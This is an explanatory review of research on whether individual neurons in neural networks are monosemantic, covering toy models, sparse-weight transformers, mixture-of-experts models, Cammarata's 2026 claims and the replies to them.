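Extra neurons with fewer connections each can improve performance, but this does not overturn the 2022 result. The gains were largest when neurons were scarce and shrank when the original network already had enough, as most of the 2022 networks did. Kong and colleagues also held the number of nonzero weights constant rather than the computing time, and current hardware does not always run sparse networks efficiently.

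In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with sparse connections. They started with all connections and kept only the largest weights after each training step, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On simple tasks involving Python code, the parts of the model needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. Some neurons were exactly monosemantic across the training data, but others still mixed concepts.

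These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the extra computation as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Do real networks have enough neurons?

A reader raised a more basic objection in the same online discussion. The main experiments have more neurons than features (k > N > d), but the reader expected language models to have more features than neurons (N > k > d). If the reader is right, the most successful experiments did not test the case that applies to language models.

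The authors agreed that real networks probably have more features than neurons, but replied that it might still be possible to have more neurons than *important* features, especially with gating, which runs only some of the neurons on each input. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to understand most of what a model does. It helps less with the goal of listing every feature for safety, since a rare feature that barely affects the loss could still matter.

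"Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models" also looks briefly at networks with fewer neurons than features. These networks learned some features with monosemantic neurons and others with polysemantic ones, instead of devoting every neuron to one feature and ignoring the rest. This was true whether or not all features were equally frequent, but the authors say they did not study the question thoroughly.

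Theory allows either outcome. In the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, features share dimensions only when a little more capacity for any one of them would reduce the loss by the same amount.

The loss function can also determine which outcome occurs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Under squared error, the networks learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, they learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So a shortage of neurons does not always produce polysemantic neurons, but avoiding polysemantic neurons can mean losing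 features. Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, so neither result transfers to them directly.

Later work on mixture-of-experts models gives some support to the hope for gating. These models divide their neurons into groups called experts and run only a few experts on each input. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that toy mixture-of-experts models became more monosemantic as the share of experts run on each input fell.

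Language models show a similar pattern. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a single neuron could detect a given concept. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models often did this almost perfectly, while those in ordinary models did much worse. This is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than a high score r in the toy model, because a neuron that reliably detects one concept may also respond to concepts that were not tested.

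## Does the result carry over to language models?

Nobody has shown that the toy-model result carries over to language models. Two of the toy-model paper's three authors, Jermyn and Schiefer, later helped to write *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), which concluded that changing a network's architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models. In 2026, several groups found that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, but none of them repeated the 2022 measurement, and most measured something quite different.

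### The 2023 verdict

The 2022 result was attractive because monosemantic networks had about the same loss as polysemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues report that later investigations on more realistic tasks suggested this was specific to the task Jermyn and colleagues had chosen. But Bricken and colleagues cite no published account of those investigations, and they do not name the tasks or say whether the networks started with negative biases, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is right, choosing a monosemantic minimum would usually mean accepting a higher loss.

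Bricken and colleagues wrote more about a related approach, which was to remove superposition by making activations sparse. They had expected this to raise the loss but thought the models would still be useful for research. Their coauthor Brian Chen trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. Superposition spreads each feature across several neurons, so it cannot occur when only one is active, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In describing these runs, they don't give the size of the models or the share of neurons that were polysemantic.

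Polysemantic units without superposition also occur in image recognition. *MonoQPM* (2026) builds on an image classifier called QPM, whose structure prevents superposition among its final features. Many of those features still respond to unrelated concepts, so MonoQPM splits them into separate concepts after training.

### Four features and one neuron

Chen also built a small example to explain his result. Each piece of text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. The feature determines the next token (a word or part of a word). The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions.

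Language models train with cross-entropy loss. For each token, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs nothing, and an even guess among n tokens costs ln n. The average loss in the example is

neuron fires for A only: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

neuron fires for A and B: ½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With the monosemantic neuron, the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability among three tokens. With the polysemantic neuron, it always splits its probability between two. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron.

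Under cross-entropy, an on/off neuron in this kind of example lowers the loss most when it is on half the time, because its state then carries the most information. A neuron for one rare feature is almost always off. With 1,000 equally common features instead of four, a neuron that fired for one of them would lower the loss by about 0.008, while a neuron that fired for 500 would lower it by 0.69.

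Squared error, which the 2022 toy model used, gives a different answer. Suppose the target is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The best prediction is the average of the targets that the model cannot tell apart, so the losses are

neuron fires for A only: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × [(⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)²] = ½

neuron fires for A and B: (½)² + (½)² = ½

The two solutions have the same squared error. They would tie for any number of equally common features, because the error then depends only on how many different predictions the model can make, whichever features it groups together. If A is more common than the others, firing for A alone is better. Bricken and colleagues also noted that squared error can be equal for the two kinds of solution or lower for the monosemantic one. The tie does not fully explain the 2022 result, since the features in that model varied in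 strength and several were usually present at once.

Chen's example proves that removing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic, but not that a wide network must have polysemantic neurons. A model with one neuron each for A, B and C could identify all four features, since all three neurons would be off for D, and its loss could fall to almost zero. Two neurons could do the same with their four on/off combinations, but each would fire for two features. With three neurons available, both solutions reach the same loss, and the example does not show which one training would find.

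Bricken and colleagues thought the problem would persist in large networks with very sparse activity, because one can consider each neuron separately, looking only at the cases where it fires. That argument holds only if features outnumber neurons, which they believed was true of language models. Even then, it rules out only fully monosemantic models, so partial improvement may still be possible.

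Anthropic's SoLU activation function, introduced in 2022, made more neurons interpretable but apparently made some others even harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning that trains a separate network with squared error to reconstruct the model's activations.

Anthropic's priorities have since changed again. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had shifted substantially over the past year from trying to decompose models completely towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

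### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons, which he had helped produce. He returned to InceptionV1, which he had helped study for *Zoom In*. Cammarata now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

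Cammarata thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which the researchers took to be superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

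Cammarata's main experiment was on the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the network's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one car neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

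This is good evidence that architecture can make neurons easier to interpret, at least in image networks, but it does not contradict Chen's example. If A and B are two kinds of car, the example predicts that a neuron will fire for both when neurons are scarce. Cammarata would call that a car neuron, while someone who counted each kind of car as a separate feature would call it polysemantic.

The same difficulty affects his figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model. He counts each neuron as two "poles", one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. In preliminary audits, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. An offshoot can differ noticeably from the original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy",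 and finally also fired for "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata sees the 90% as a rough guide, acknowledging that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. The contrast with 2023 is still large. By his account, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But that model had only one layer and 512 neurons, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

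His colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more detailed study of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations each time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

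AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly.

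Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated their finding in 2022, when they noticed that many neurons look polysemantic only in their weak responses. Tigges and colleagues add evidence that those responses matter little to the model's predictions.

### What the other studies measure

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the correct verb, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

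Part of the improvement over earlier work came from measuring the neurons' own activations. Previous studies measured the layer's output after its final weight matrix, which mixes the neurons together, and needed circuits about 100 times larger. The result makes neurons a practical unit for tracing a model's computations, but a neuron that helps choose verbs may also respond to many other things the test sentences did not contain.

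In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. In a language model, each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

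This measure can differ widely from the 2022 score. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has one meaning. Under the 2022 method, a neuron that fired equally for those two subjects and nothing else would have a score r of 0.5, far below the cutoff of 0.999.

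Neurons selected partly by their outputs have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

The recent experiment closest in design to the 2022 work had a negative result. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units of an image model on a grid and added a penalty that pulls neighbours' weights towards each other. They trained nine models at three penalty strengths and measured how each neuron's activation was distributed over 100 image classes:

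M = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of that distribution, a measure of how evenly it is spread, and H_max is the largest value H can take. A neuron that fires for only one class scores 1, and one that fires equally for all 100 classes scores 0.

The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest one, a difference well within chance. A neuron that responded equally to about 34 of the classes would score the same. The penalty did change how the neurons worked together. The 16 neurons that responded most to a class had 2.79 times as much effect on the model's output as a random set of 16, up from 1.68 times without the penalty. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Because the score treats image classes as the only features, it would miss a neuron that responded only to fur or wheels.

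| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Share of a neuron's response that goes to its strongest feature, from a complete list | About half of 1,024 neurons above 0.999 |
| Ranka and colleagues | How narrowly a neuron's activation is spread over 100 image classes | 0.234 without the penalty, 0.236 with it |
| Cammarata | Whether a neuron's positive or negative activations have one main job | About 90% |
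| Tigges and colleagues | Rise in loss after removing weak activations | 2.9% after removing 92.2% |
| Arora and colleagues | Number of neurons needed for one behaviour | About 200 |
| Shone and Dunlap | How often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | 1% or fewer of sampled cases |

The language-model figures cannot be converted into the 2022 score, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. In the toy model, half the neurons were monosemantic, which was enough to give every feature its own neuron, and the test for monosemanticity was much stricter than Cammarata's. Cammarata's 90% therefore does not mean that the neurons it describes are cleaner than those in the toy model.

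### Is there superposition among the neurons?

Bricken and colleagues thought that the neuron layers of language models, known as MLP layers, probably use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like it occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Her last reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a network's weights into components, found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. This evidence depends on how reliably VPD finds all the components.

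She limits the claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not need to compress features anywhere. Her account resembles the 2022 toy model, in which the matrix P compresses the features first and the neurons then separate them. If she is right, that part of the toy model was realistic.

Even if a language model had no superposition, its neurons might still be polysemantic, as some were in Chen's models without superposition. The success of sparse autoencoders does not settle whether language models have superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that such methods can find interpretable features even in models without it.

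### Replies to the optimistic reading

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center also criticised it, estimating that people can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. That could be true even if most neurons are readable, because labelling a model's parts is only a first step towards understanding how they work together.

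Not all researchers at Anthropic share the optimism about neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. But they gave this description as background to a study of a one-layer model, so it is not a new measurement to compare with Shone and Dunlap's.

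A more specific objection concerns the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a description of a neuron should predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, where unexpected and harmful behaviour is most likely. The post suggests testing the Goodfire methods on nonsense text, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. This matters especially for safety, because a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text might do something else in a rare and dangerous case.

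The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests whether Goodfire's finding about weak activations applies to other models. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction by going through the neurons involved would therefore take more work in a larger model.

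The group also found a possible reason why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective. A router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons process only a sorted selection of text. When the researchers sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

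These results are about how many neurons a model needs and how selective those neurons look, so they don't test Cammarata's 90% estimate. Next, inneratom-ai plan to test it by labelling neurons.
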